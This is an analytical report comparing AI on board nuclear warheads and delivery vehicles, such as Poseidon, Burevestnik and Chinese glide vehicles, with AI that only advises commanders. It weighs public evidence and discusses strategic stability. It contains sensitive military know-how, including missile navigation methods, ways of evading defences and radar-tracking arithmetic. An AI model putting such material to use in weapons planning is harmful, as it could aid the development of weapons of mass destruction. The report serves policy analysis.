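# AI Inside Nuclear Warheads and Delivery Systems, Compared with AI That Only Advises Commanders

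## Nuclear forces, AI and the claim under test

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their nuclear forces include the weapons and the people and machines that watch for an attack, carry orders and maintain the equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) divides this "nuclear enterprise" into four parts: the explosive devices, the vehicles that deliver them, the platforms that support those vehicles (submarines, air bases, missile silos), and the command and communications network that connects the other three. All four use computers. Lin describes AI as just another way of programming a computer, so it could in principle go anywhere in a nuclear force where a computer is already used.

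*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) uses "artificial intelligence" for a wide set of techniques that let computers solve problems that once required human cognition, and notes that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes ordinary. This report compares two uses of AI in nuclear forces. Onboard AI runs inside a warhead or its carrier and can affect what the weapon does without human approval. Advisory AI produces warnings, assessments and options for people, who then decide. The claim under test is that onboard AI is more destabilising than AI that gives commanders overall guidance.

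There is little public evidence on either kind of AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) found in a background paper that all nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in advanced military AI, but that secrecy severely limits what outsiders can learn about its nuclear uses. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveys three of the nine and relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports because official documents leave so much out. The literature therefore deals more with what AI could do in a nuclear force than with confirmed systems.

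### From sensor to detonation

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command than other states do, so the standard account of how a nuclear response would unfold is largely American.

US and Russian satellites first detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile, so two independent kinds of measurement can confirm or contradict each other. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describe how the United States handles a warning. A satellite detection alerts the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, where analysts compare it with the radar data and check the missile's calculated path and probable target. They pass the warning to military and political leaders only if they believe the threat is real. In Russia, an automated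 warning goes straight to the leadership, while a duty operator reports separately and can argue for blocking it.

After a warning, staff advise leaders on what seems to be happening and what they could do about it. Hruby and Miller put the decision time in an attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles at about 15 minutes. The national leader or leaders then decide, and the order travels down a human chain of command. Lin stresses that no known arrangement has a literal button that ignites a missile's engines. The chain exists both to get a genuine order to the launchers and to prevent a launch without one. Crews carry out the launch, the weapon flies, and the warhead arms and detonates at the end of the flight.

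A warhead is the part that contains the nuclear explosive. A delivery vehicle carries it to the target, and can be a missile, a glide vehicle, an aircraft, a torpedo or a drone. Nearly everything in the chain before the flight belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2). In US doctrine, NC2 is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear operations, and it has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. NC3 is the means of carrying out those functions. Hruby and Miller count more than 200 individual systems in the American version.

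Advisory AI differs from onboard AI in that a person reviews its output before it takes effect. It might combine satellite and radar data, flag a probable launch, or set out possible responses. It can also be used in peacetime planning, where Lin considers it potentially helpful for working out a cruise missile's best flight path. The route determines how the weapon flies, but the AI is still advisory as long as planners review the route and decide whether to use it.

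In automated launch, a system would order or carry out a nuclear launch without a fresh human decision. Lin says that no serious proposal would entrust that decision to a computer. This may be slightly overstated, since Hruby and Miller discuss two American military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who recommended an AI-based system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs". The closest known system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate after an attack had cut off the leadership. By the usual account, even Perimeter passes launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Automated launch needs its own category because grouping it under "AI in command" would make advisory AI look far more dangerous than it is, and grouping it under "autonomous nuclear weapons" would do the same to AI on board a missile.

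Onboard AI operates during flight, at least on a missile. Boulanin, and Hruby and Miller, describe three onboard uses: navigation, manoeuvre and finding targets. But an uncrewed platform, meaning an aircraft or vessel that carries nuclear weapons with nobody on board, could go on patrol long before anyone orders an attack. Its software would be running while leaders were still deciding, or even when there was no crisis.

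Writers on military AI use three phrases to describe the human role. A human "in the loop" makes the final decision, a human "on the loop" supervises the machine, and with the human "out of the loop" the machine is fully autonomous. These phrases don't specify which decision is meant. For example, a leader can make the final decision to launch a weapon that then operates fully autonomously.

### Second strike and strategic stability

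Whether any of this destabilises deterrence depends on what has kept it stable. Deterrence between nuclear states depends on each side believing that the other could manage a second strike, which is retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming first strike has been nearly impossible because the attacker doesn't know where all the other side's submarines and mobile launchers are, and has no missiles precise and fast enough to destroy the silos before the missiles inside them are launched. Some weapons would survive and be used to retaliate.

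Strategic stability has many definitions. Boulanin defines it as countries being confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent. Dividing the concept into two parts is more useful for comparing technologies. Crisis stability means that no state has a strong incentive to strike first when a confrontation turns dangerous. Arms-race stability means that no state has a strong incentive to rush to acquire new nuclear weapons in ordinary times.

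One technology can damage both crisis stability and arms-race stability, even when it works correctly. Hruby and Miller consider AI that searches satellite images for missiles on mobile launchers as crews prepare to fire. This would give the watching side earlier warning of a launch. But a watched country with a small arsenal might fear losing its second strike and plan to launch as soon as a warning comes in, which would weaken crisis stability. It might also build more missiles, which would weaken arms-race stability.

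AI may be destabilising even if it doesn't work. Boulanin and his contributors worry that a state might change its doctrine, or field untested technology, merely because it believes another state's AI could defeat its retaliatory force. Whether a weapon is destabilising is therefore a separate question from whether it is reliable, and one that performs exactly as intended can still give an adversary a reason to shoot first.

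### Written rules and learned ones

Software can get its behaviour in two ways, and the difference matters both for AI inside warheads and delivery systems and for AI that only advises commanders. In rule-based software, people write instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Hruby and Miller give aircraft autopilots and the feedback controls of nuclear power plants as examples. Writing the rules is laborious, but at least in principle an engineer can trace the steps from input to output and see why the system acted as it did.

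Machine learning replaces much of the rule-writing with examples. Boulanin illustrates this with the task of telling cats from dogs in photographs, which people do easily but can hardly describe in mathematical terms. During training, engineers run a large set of pictures through a program that adjusts its many internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit. Applying the finished parameters to a new picture is called inference. The parameters contain everything the system has learned, but as Lin explains, people generally cannot turn them back into comprehensible rules.

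Rule-based software fails in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, while a learned system can fail when its input is unlike its training data, and it may give no sign that anything is wrong. Hruby and Miller call this brittle failure. Training data are a particular problem in the nuclear case because there is very little experience of the events that matter most, and developers would have to fill the gap with simulations.

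Nuclear forces already use rule-based AI, both on board missiles and in systems that inform commanders. SIPRI's background paper lists it in early-warning systems, where it identifies a missile's launch and trajectory for human operators to validate, in the secure transmission of launch orders, and in the targeting and steering of missiles. If any software on board a missile counted as onboard AI, the claim would cover weapons that have been in service for decades. The newer worry is about software built with machine learning and software with more freedom to act. Hruby and Miller cite Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, who expected nuclear systems to stay rule-based because the consequences of failure are so severe. They may be right, but Boulanin reported in 2019 that several countries were exploring machine learning to control hypersonic vehicles, which fly too fast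 for manual operation.

Learning and autonomy are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. A machine-learning system may be used only to write summaries for a general, while a missile controlled entirely by fixed rules can fly from launch to impact with no human contact.

### When a nuclear weapon counts as fully autonomous

Hruby and Miller base their test on the usual notion of a lethal autonomous weapon, one that can identify, select and engage a target without meaningful human control. They write that full autonomy for a nuclear weapon would include the ability to change trajectory, detect and avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target automatically, loiter, or return home, all without human engagement.

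An ordinary ballistic missile fails this test because people choose its target and course before launch, even though it then has no contact with them and needs modest autonomy to hold its trajectory. Nuclear weapons launched from crewed aircraft and submarines fail for the same reason. In 2021 Hruby and Miller concluded that no fully autonomous nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle existed.

Boulanin's apparent disagreement with Hruby and Miller is mostly about wording. He writes that land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles already operate "de facto autonomously" once launched, meaning that nobody is flying them. Hruby and Miller are asking whether the missile's software has anything left to choose, and on a ballistic missile it has almost nothing.

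Most of the interesting cases lie between a ballistic missile and full autonomy. They are usually called "semi-autonomous", a term writers also apply to remote control. A narrower sense is more useful for nuclear weapons, in which a semi-autonomous weapon steers itself towards a target and along a course that people set beforehand. The boundary with full autonomy is still blurry. A glide vehicle that swerves around an interceptor and then continues to its preset target has one of the abilities on Hruby and Miller's list, but lacks what is probably the most important one, picking the target. Their list ends in "or", so a strict reader could call the vehicle fully autonomous, though a less literal reader could disagree. For a real weapon, such as Russia's nuclear-armed torpedo Poseidon, it is more useful to ask which of these abilities it has than to argue about the label.

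### "Guidance", the claim and its rival

The word "guidance" is ambiguous. In missile engineering it means steering, but in the claim "overall guidance" means advice to people. The literature uses both senses, sometimes in the same document. Hruby and Miller describe a command centre in Moscow that gives senior officers "guidance on possible responses", and a few pages later they list guidance beside navigation and targeting as a field of military AI research. Read in the engineering sense, the claim would compare AI on board a missile with AI that steers a missile, which are not distinct categories. A report of AI-assisted missile guidance is therefore evidence about onboard AI.

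The strongest version of the claim concerns fully autonomous weapons with learned software, and it rests on three arguments. First, the weapon acts directly on its software's errors, without the human review that might catch an error in advice. Second, an adversary cannot predict an attack by a weapon that can manoeuvre, loiter or pick its own target, and Hruby and Miller think this may make the adversary more likely to assume the worst and escalate. Third, leaders lose command of a weapon that is out of contact. They cannot recall it, that is, order it to turn back or disarm, even if they learn within minutes that they were wrong.

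The strongest counter-claim is about the decision to launch. Advisory AI can affect whether anyone makes that decision, while onboard AI does most of its work in a missile after it has been made. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, fears that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, and that they may not know AI helped to shape it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that people won't hand the launch decision to machines, but that AI could already be raising the risk that people choose war.

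The relevant advice can also concern conventional war. SIPRI (2025) defines nuclear escalation as the growth of a conventional conflict past a critical threshold until it ends in nuclear use, and Lin considers this a much more likely path to nuclear war than an attack out of nowhere. On that view, an AI system that helps run a conventional air campaign belongs in the comparison. Advisory systems are also more numerous, since Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the military AI now in use as primarily decision support. Chatham House also sees a benefit in early warning, where faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate.

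## What AI on board a nuclear weapon would do, and which weapons come close

After launch, a weapon with nobody on board has to work out where it is and follow a route. It may also have to avoid defences, find its target, wait for an order or come back. Engineers found ways to do most of this decades ago without machine learning, so it is useful to ask, for each job, what learned software would add to the older method.

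The jobs also differ in how much human control they remove. Software that calculates a position has no influence on what the weapon attacks, while software that recognises targets might have a great deal.

### Finding a position and choosing a path

Inertial navigation is the basic way to find a position without satellites. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up from a known starting point. This needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but small measuring errors build up over time. On a ballistic missile the errors stay small, because the engines burn for a few minutes and the warhead then coasts along a path that its speed and gravity have already fixed. A cruise missile or a torpedo travels under power for hours and needs an outside reference to correct the errors. Satellite signals are the most convenient reference, but an enemy can jam them and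 seawater blocks them.

Designers have long had other references for navigation. The American Trident II, a submarine-launched ballistic missile, uses the stars. According to Saalman, a control system manoeuvres the missile after the main engines stop so it can take a star sighting and update its inertial estimate. Late Cold War cruise missiles measured the height of the ground beneath them and compared it with a stored map.

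All these methods turn sensor readings into an estimate of position. Machine learning would mainly make the matching more tolerant. A program trained on many pictures of the ground might recognise a valley under snow where a simple comparison with a stored picture would fail. But the weapon would still go where its planners sent it, so better navigation alone does little to support the claim that onboard AI is destabilising. Accuracy is the exception, because a more accurate missile is a greater threat to the other side's silos, but older methods already made missiles accurate enough to threaten them.

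Choosing a path means setting the next turn, climb or dive based on the weapon's estimated position, the target's location, the remaining fuel or speed, and a map of terrain and known defences. For older cruise missiles, human planners did nearly all of this before launch. They set a series of points along the route, and an autopilot kept the missile on course between them and followed fixed rules for climbing over rising ground.

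A rocket boosts a hypersonic glide vehicle, which then glides and manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Engineers struggle to model how air behaves at such speeds. Learned control software is attractive because it can adjust from simulated and real flights instead of relying on an exact formula. Such software may only keep the vehicle stable on a course that people set. Letting software change the course is a much bigger step, because the vehicle would then follow a route that no planner had reviewed. Reports of "AI control" of hypersonic weapons often don't make clear whether the software only keeps the vehicle stable or can also change its course.

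### Avoiding defences and recognising targets

A weapon that avoids defences or obstacles in its way first has to detect them. Sensors would pick up a radar beam, a sonar pulse, an approaching interceptor or an underwater ridge, and the AI would decide whether to change course. The older approach doesn't require the weapon to detect anything. Planners route it around known radars and program turns in advance to make it harder to intercept. The weapon makes those turns whether or not an interceptor is there.

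A report that a missile manoeuvred during a test is weak evidence of AI. To show that the missile reacted to something, its makers would have to show what it detected and that it would otherwise have flown differently. Fixed rules can also produce a reaction if their programmers foresaw the situation. Machine learning would help most with detection, such as telling a warship's sonar from the noise of ordinary shipping. Hruby and Miller thought in 2021 that manoeuvrability was the greatest operational benefit of autonomy for nuclear weapons, because it would allow longer uncrewed routes that avoid missile defences and obstacles.

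Most nuclear targets, such as cities, silos and naval bases, stay in place, so planners can give the weapon their coordinates and it doesn't need to recognise them. A large nuclear explosion also makes up for an error that would make a conventional warhead useless. Some cruise missiles compare a camera image with a stored picture near the end of the flight, but only to confirm that they have reached the place people chose.

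Recognition is more useful against mobile targets, such as an aircraft carrier or a missile on a mobile launcher. It means identifying a particular object as the target in a radar, infrared or camera image. Anti-ship missiles have done a crude version of this for decades by homing in on a strong radar echo. Machine-learning software might distinguish a carrier from a tanker, or a real launcher from a decoy, at least when the scene resembles its training data. Hruby and Miller expected that interest in pursuing mobile targets could grow. They also saw a possible benefit, since locating targets more precisely might let a state manage with fewer or smaller warheads.

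Selecting the target on board takes more control away from people than any other function. If planners specify only a type of ship and a search area, the software determines which ship the weapon destroys. A weapon that could hunt for mobile launchers would also threaten a country's second-strike capability. But AI on the ground that searches satellite images for the launchers would threaten it too, so this danger doesn't depend on the AI being on board.

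### Waiting, returning and the warhead itself

Some weapons could wait in the air or under the sea before attacking, or return without attacking. The AI on board would decide whether to keep waiting, attack or return based on the time, the fuel, the state of the machinery and any messages from commanders.

A weapon can wait without AI, as a sea mine does, and needs only a receiver and a switch to start when a signal arrives. Older uncrewed machines were limited by their fuel and by having nobody aboard to deal with a breakdown. During the Cold War the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for long periods, but crews flew them and could bring them home. On a long patrol without a crew, machine-learning software would help with the routine work a crew normally does, such as noticing that a pump is failing or keeping clear of passing ships. Commanders' ability to recall the vehicle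 would depend mostly on whether they could communicate with it.

There is much less to decide inside the warhead. Safety devices keep it from arming outside the conditions of a real flight, and a fuze triggers the explosion where planners intended. Designers want these parts to behave identically every time and to be simple enough to check, and learned software would make both harder.

There is almost no public evidence of AI inside warheads. Hruby and Miller's examples of autonomy are missiles, torpedoes, glide vehicles and aircraft, and Saalman also deals with delivery systems and their supporting equipment. She writes that multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets, are "not thought to employ AI". She does find that American weapons laboratories use AI for modelling and simulation to help maintain the stockpile,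 and that an Indian defence laboratory uses it to streamline the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni series. An engineer reviews a simulation before it affects a weapon, so this is much closer to advice than to onboard AI.

AI inside nuclear warheads is currently hypothetical, although secrecy could hide a lot, and outsiders would probably see nothing whether or not it existed. The real cases to argue about are all delivery systems.

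### Poseidon

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced two Russian weapons that would strain the older methods, a very large torpedo called Poseidon and a cruise missile called Burevestnik. Each carries a nuclear warhead and runs on a small nuclear reactor, which removes the usual limit on its range.

A submarine would launch Poseidon far from its target, probably a port or a coastal city. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026), by Nilsen, who covers the Russian Arctic for the Norwegian news site *Barents Observer*, gives Poseidon a reported length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, puts the length at about 20 metres and the top speed at 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 kilometres an hour). Because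 these reports disagree even on the length, outsiders are unlikely to know much about the software.

Even at that top speed, a journey of 10,000 kilometres would take more than three days. Navigation would be a serious problem because the vehicle can't receive satellite signals at depth and its inertial errors would build up throughout the journey. But a very large warhead makes precision less important. *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, says Putin has claimed that Poseidon's power far exceeds that of Sarmat, Russia's new intercontinental ballistic missile.

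Putin claimed a successful test of Poseidon in late October 2025. According to his remarks, quoted by Nilsen, Russia launched the vehicle from a submarine with its booster engine and then started the reactor, which ran "for a certain period of time". Nilsen cites no outside confirmation. If true, this is an achievement in propulsion, but it does not show how Poseidon navigates or whether it can detect anything. In May 2026, TASS reported, Putin said that work on Poseidon and Burevestnik was in its "final stage".

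Outsiders have been able to track the ships that carry Poseidon much better than the weapon itself. According to Nilsen, surface vessels and the submarine *Belgorod* have carried it into Arctic waters for testing. *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines in a class built for Poseidon, left the shipyard for the White Sea on 17 August 2026. Russian military blogs reported the departure, but neither the shipyard nor state media had published anything official about it when Nilsen wrote. The submarine can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. It was due to enter service in 2020, which is a reason to be cautious about Russian schedules.

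Hruby and Miller's 2021 assessment of Poseidon's autonomy is still the best from outside. They couldn't tell whether Poseidon would follow a preprogrammed route or detect obstacles and steer around them. Its reactor could power the demanding computers used to avoid obstacles, but the designers would also need sensors, training data and a lot of algorithm development. They reasoned that, because the warhead is so large, Poseidon probably goes to a detonation point that people choose before launch. They judged it "probably semi-autonomous" but said they could not verify this. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 give no reason to revise that judgement. Journalists often call Poseidon autonomous, but they may mean only that nobody steers it.

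Russian commentators go considerably further. Dmitry Boltenkov, a military expert whom 凤凰网 quotes from *Izvestia*, says that Poseidon could sit motionless in the ocean until it receives a signal, then start up and carry out its mission. Other experts in the article guess that the first vehicles will be on duty before 2030. Such a patrol would make Poseidon an uncrewed platform with a nuclear weapon at sea before anyone had ordered an attack. William Alberque, a former NATO and US arms control official, also thinks that Poseidon could in theory stay at sea for long periods as a second-strike weapon, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of a *Telegraph* article. Neither man offers evidence that Russia has tested such a patrol, and waiting at sea would require a receiver and a reliable reactor more than AI.

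Boltenkov also says that Poseidon could attack groups of enemy ships, though this is only a commentator's suggestion for now. A carrier group could move well over a thousand kilometres during a three-day approach, so Poseidon would need either updates from outside or its own sensors and recognition software. If Russia ever demonstrated such an attack at long range, it would be much better evidence of onboard AI.

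Experts also disagree about whether the weapon could approach unnoticed. *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, an article about the same submarine in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice, raises the concern that Poseidon would be loud at high speed and NATO's sonars could detect it quickly. It could move slowly to stay quiet, but the journey would then take much longer than three days and make navigation harder. Learned software would be more valuable on a slow approach, which may be a better reason to expect it on Poseidon than any official statement so far.

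### Burevestnik and Avangard

Russia's claims about Burevestnik are more detailed. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. That is an average of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, about the speed of an airliner. Observador's *Putin apresenta míssil de cruzeiro nuclear "único no mundo"* (2025), a Portuguese report on the announcement, says Gerasimov claimed that the missile had completed all its vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, showing that it could evade defences. He also said it could hit heavily protected sites at any distance with guaranteed precision.

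Planners could have programmed all of this into the route before launch. A missile can turn and climb on schedule without detecting a radar or an interceptor. The "unpredictable flight path" that Putin describes doesn't require AI either. Burevestnik's range is almost unlimited, so planners could send it around the far side of a continent, and the defenders wouldn't know which direction it was coming from. For them, most of what is new about the missile therefore comes from its reactor.

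There are also reasons to doubt how well the missile works. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*, a Canadian news report on the October test, says many Western experts are sceptical, partly because a nuclear engine could be very unreliable. An explosion at a White Sea test range in August 2019 killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. Russia never named the weapon involved, but the United States said it was Burevestnik. *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, reports that US intelligence and Western analysts had counted at least 13 tests by 2019 and considered only two even partly successful. It adds that the Russian defence ministry released no footage of the 2025 flight.

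Official accounts of the programme's progress aren't very consistent either. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023. He said in October 2025 that the decisive tests were over, and in May 2026 that the work was in its final stage. By August 2026 Russia seemed to be preparing another test. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season*, reported aircraft and ships in place around Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, apparently to monitor launches. Open-source analysts spotted two Il-976 aircraft there, which track missiles and record test data. Russia has no others of this type, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). Further tests are normal for a new missile and don't prove that the earlier claims were false. But the aircraft show only that Russia was preparing for something, not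 what software the missile carries.

In 2021, Hruby and Miller found no open-source detail about Burevestnik's autonomous technology. They noted that Russia had announced a missile that could stay in the air for days and potentially loiter or change course, which would require sensors, data and algorithms for safe flight. They added that Burevestnik in particular would have to fail safely, because a crash could scatter material from its reactor as well as its warhead. If Gerasimov's figures are right, the 2025 flight lasted hours, not days. He claimed that the missile manoeuvred, but not that it loitered.

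Avangard, Russia's nuclear-armed hypersonic glide vehicle, gets less attention in discussions of AI. Hruby and Miller wrote that it could have some limited autonomy, but that observers didn't believe it had full or sophisticated autonomy, though this assessment may be out of date. Avangard must have software for the continuous automatic control that a glide vehicle needs. Outsiders can't tell from watching a test whether any of that software uses machine learning or can change the route.

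### China's missiles

For China, Saalman's survey is the most useful source because it cites a reference for each system. Its summary states that China "has integrated precision-guidance and manoeuvrability" in the DF-26 missile and in hypersonic glide vehicles, and lists them among systems with functions that AI may be enhancing. The chapter itself is much more cautious and describes them as the systems with the strongest potential for AI.

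The DF-26 is an intermediate-range ballistic missile. Saalman writes that it relies on precision strike, which AI pattern recognition "would" enhance against moving ships, and cites the missile's entry in a database at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Saalman argues that AI would be useful here but doesn't claim that anyone has found it in the missile. The argument is plausible because a ship moves while the missile is in flight, so something has to correct the aim. But an older kind of seeker or an update from outside could do that. The correction also matters most with a conventional warhead, which has to hit or nearly hit the ship.

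Saalman says the chances of China incorporating AI for manoeuvre, autonomous control and avoiding interceptors "increase exponentially" with glide vehicles. Her most concrete example is reported work at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy on using AI to predict the course of hypersonic vehicles. Defenders would use this to track someone else's weapon, so it isn't evidence of AI on board a Chinese one. She also mentions China's August 2021 test of a glide vehicle that travelled through low orbit before heading for its target, but planners could have set that unusual flight path in advance. Chinese research on the "cooperative guidance and control" of hypersonic vehicles flying in formation is more relevant, and one of her references is a 2017 journal article. This research is good evidence of interest, but a published algorithm can be far from ready for use in a nuclear weapon.

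The main vehicle in question is the DF-ZF. Hruby and Miller described "wide speculation" that it could carry a nuclear warhead and was at least partly autonomous, and noted that Chinese officials had confirmed neither. Five years later, Saalman wrote that it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional payload, but she made no similar claim about its autonomy.

The case for the CJ-10 is the weakest of the three. Saalman says this subsonic cruise missile is "purportedly" able to carry a nuclear warhead and "potentially" incorporates AI for manoeuvre, targeting and stealth. If either claim is wrong, the CJ-10 isn't an example of onboard AI in a nuclear weapon. She cites a page by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US group that campaigns for missile defences. Hruby and Miller also list the CJ-10 among systems for which there is "some evidence" of autonomy through AI. However, the summary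 of Saalman's survey lists it under "autonomy and swarm" without the words "purportedly" or "potentially".

China does research that could lead to onboard AI, and it has missiles that could use it. But the public record doesn't establish that any Chinese nuclear weapon carries learned software, and it contains nothing to suggest it for the submarine-launched JL-2 and JL-3, which Saalman finds absent from Chinese discussions of AI. The missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead deserve the most attention. An engineer could develop a learned seeker for the conventional version, where a failure would lose only one missile, and the military could later put it on the nuclear version without any visible change.

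### The B-21 and American missiles

The United States is building a nuclear-capable bomber, the B-21 Raider, that could fly without a crew. Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that the plan included optional autonomy only for non-nuclear missions, and that people would control all nuclear missions. Every American statement they had found was clear that the country didn't plan to put autonomy into nuclear weapons or their delivery vehicles.

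This policy restricts how the air force uses the bomber more than it restricts the bomber's capabilities. Hruby and Miller describe a design with enough onboard reconnaissance, targeting and self-defence to operate in the most hostile environments. If the air force adopts the autonomous option, the same aircraft could fly conventional missions without a crew and nuclear missions with one. A later government could drop the restriction without building a new aircraft, and an adversary couldn't verify the restriction by looking at the bomber from outside. The restriction is still meaningful, and it is more explicit than anything Russia or China has said about a particular delivery vehicle in the sources above.

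On the published evidence, AI helps crews, planners and mechanics in American nuclear forces but doesn't steer the weapons. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident II missile, and she writes that the land-based Minuteman III isn't programmed to learn or adapt as an AI system is. She did find indications of AI in maintenance, intelligence gathering, decision-making and communications for the B-52H, an older nuclear-capable bomber. For example, small drones collect data on the aircraft's surface for inspection on the ground.

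### Conventional autonomy since 2021

One reason to expect little onboard AI in nuclear weapons has been that the technology wasn't good enough. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that vehicles still needed fast computers that used little energy and had very quick links to their sensors. Algorithms still had trouble recognising objects reliably, responding in real time, planning routes without GPS and resisting cyberattacks. Most vehicles in use, civilian or military, therefore relied on remote control or human help.

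Conventional systems have since made progress on parts of that list. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, rode in the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, while AI flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. Saalman writes that the aircraft flew at more than 550 miles an hour and came within 1,000 feet of each other. AI has also flown an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, in formation with an F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear weapons. Such flights make it difficult to argue that AI can't respond quickly enough. The air force remains careful, however, and in a related programme to test autonomy in F-16s, a pilot on board will monitor the software and be able to control it.

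AI has also become better at recognising objects, though the clearest examples are in orbit. Saalman cites a report that AI on China's Jilin-1 satellite identified small objects with 95 per cent precision in 2022, and another that a Chinese satellite with AI tracked the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* that year. Recognising objects is easier from a satellite than from a missile, because the satellite's view is more regular and people can check the result before anyone acts on it. A missile would have to recognise its target from a changing angle, perhaps despite deliberate deception, with no one to correct a mistake.

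In September 2026, the US Navy and the Royal Navy launched a torpedo from XV *Excalibur*, an uncrewed British submarine that is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes, at a range in Scotland. The torpedo was an exercise version of the American Mk 48, a conventional weapon that crewed submarines normally fire. New Atlas' *US and UK achieve historic first with drone submarine torpedo launch* reports that the project took seven months from approval to completion. The test involved nothing nuclear, but it shows that two navies can quickly fit a heavy weapon to a small uncrewed submarine.

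The torpedo firing is weaker evidence about AI. New Atlas calls the submarine autonomous but doesn't explain how the firing was commanded, so a person may well have sent the order. The report also doesn't describe the submarine finding its own target or navigating a long way without help. An attack on a fixed point across an ocean would depend much more on navigation than on the ability to release a torpedo at a test range. A better indicator for Poseidon would be an uncrewed submarine that completed a voyage of several days at depth and arrived close to its intended destination.

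Progress in conventional weapons also reaches nuclear ones slowly, because a state can't risk losing a nuclear weapon in a trial the way a navy can risk an experimental submarine. Hruby and Miller thought nuclear uses of AI were moving more slowly than other military uses, "or perhaps more covertly". Nobody can steer each drone in a large swarm, which gives conventional forces a reason to remove people that nuclear forces mostly lack. Hruby and Miller expected states to add better manoeuvring and some target recognition to nuclear delivery vehicles over time, with full autonomy taking longer. They thought full autonomy could become more attractive if air and space defences improved substantially, or if stockpiles shrank and each remaining weapon had to be more certain of getting through.

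## Flight paths that are harder to track and predict

States that put learned software into nuclear delivery vehicles will probably do so mainly to get past missile defences. A vehicle that can evade an interceptor also has a path that the other side can't calculate in advance. Some analysts think this makes onboard AI destabilising, while others think evasion could make deterrence safer. Both groups tend to credit AI with effects that come from low flight and manoeuvre, so this section starts with how tracking works.

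### How a defender follows a missile

The satellites that detect a launch by its heat can also locate it and determine roughly which way the missile is heading. Once the engine stops, the missile becomes much fainter, and most early-warning satellites can no longer track it. Ground radar takes over when the missile rises above the radar's horizon. It measures the missile's distance and direction, and repeated measurements give its speed.

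A ballistic missile's warhead only coasts after the engines stop, so the defender needs little more than one measurement of its position and velocity. A computer calculates the warhead's path from there to the ground, which gives the predicted impact point. Small measurement errors do little harm. If the radar gets the sideways speed wrong by 10 metres per second, the prediction will be off by 2.4 kilometres after four minutes. That is usually accurate enough to tell an attack on a missile base from an attack on the capital, and to send an interceptor towards a point where it can meet the warhead.

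A glide vehicle can use the air to push itself sideways. If it accelerates sideways at a rate a for a time t, it ends up about ½at² from where it would otherwise have been. At 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, it could be 9 kilometres to either side of the predicted point after one minute, and about 140 kilometres after four. The predicted impact point has then become a band nearly 300 kilometres wide. These numbers don't describe any particular weapon, and a real vehicle couldn't keep turning like this indefinitely, because turning slows it down. But they show why the defender has to keep watching a manoeuvring vehicle, whereas a few good measurements might be enough to predict where a ballistic warhead will land.

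### What low flight does to warning time

Low flight makes this continuous watching harder. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything that is far away and low. The distance at which a missile comes into view can be calculated from a right-angled triangle formed by the centre of the Earth, the radar and the missile. The side from the centre to the radar is the Earth's radius, R, about 6,371 kilometres, and the longest side, from the centre to the missile, is R + h, where h is the missile's altitude. The angle at the centre is then arccos(R/(R+h)) in radians, and multiplying it by R gives the distance along the ground.

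| Altitude of the missile | Distance at which it comes into view | Time to arrival at 3 km per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | about 500 km | 3 minutes |
| 40 km | about 710 km | 4 minutes |
| 90 km | about 1,060 km | 6 minutes |
| 500 km | about 2,450 km | 14 minutes |

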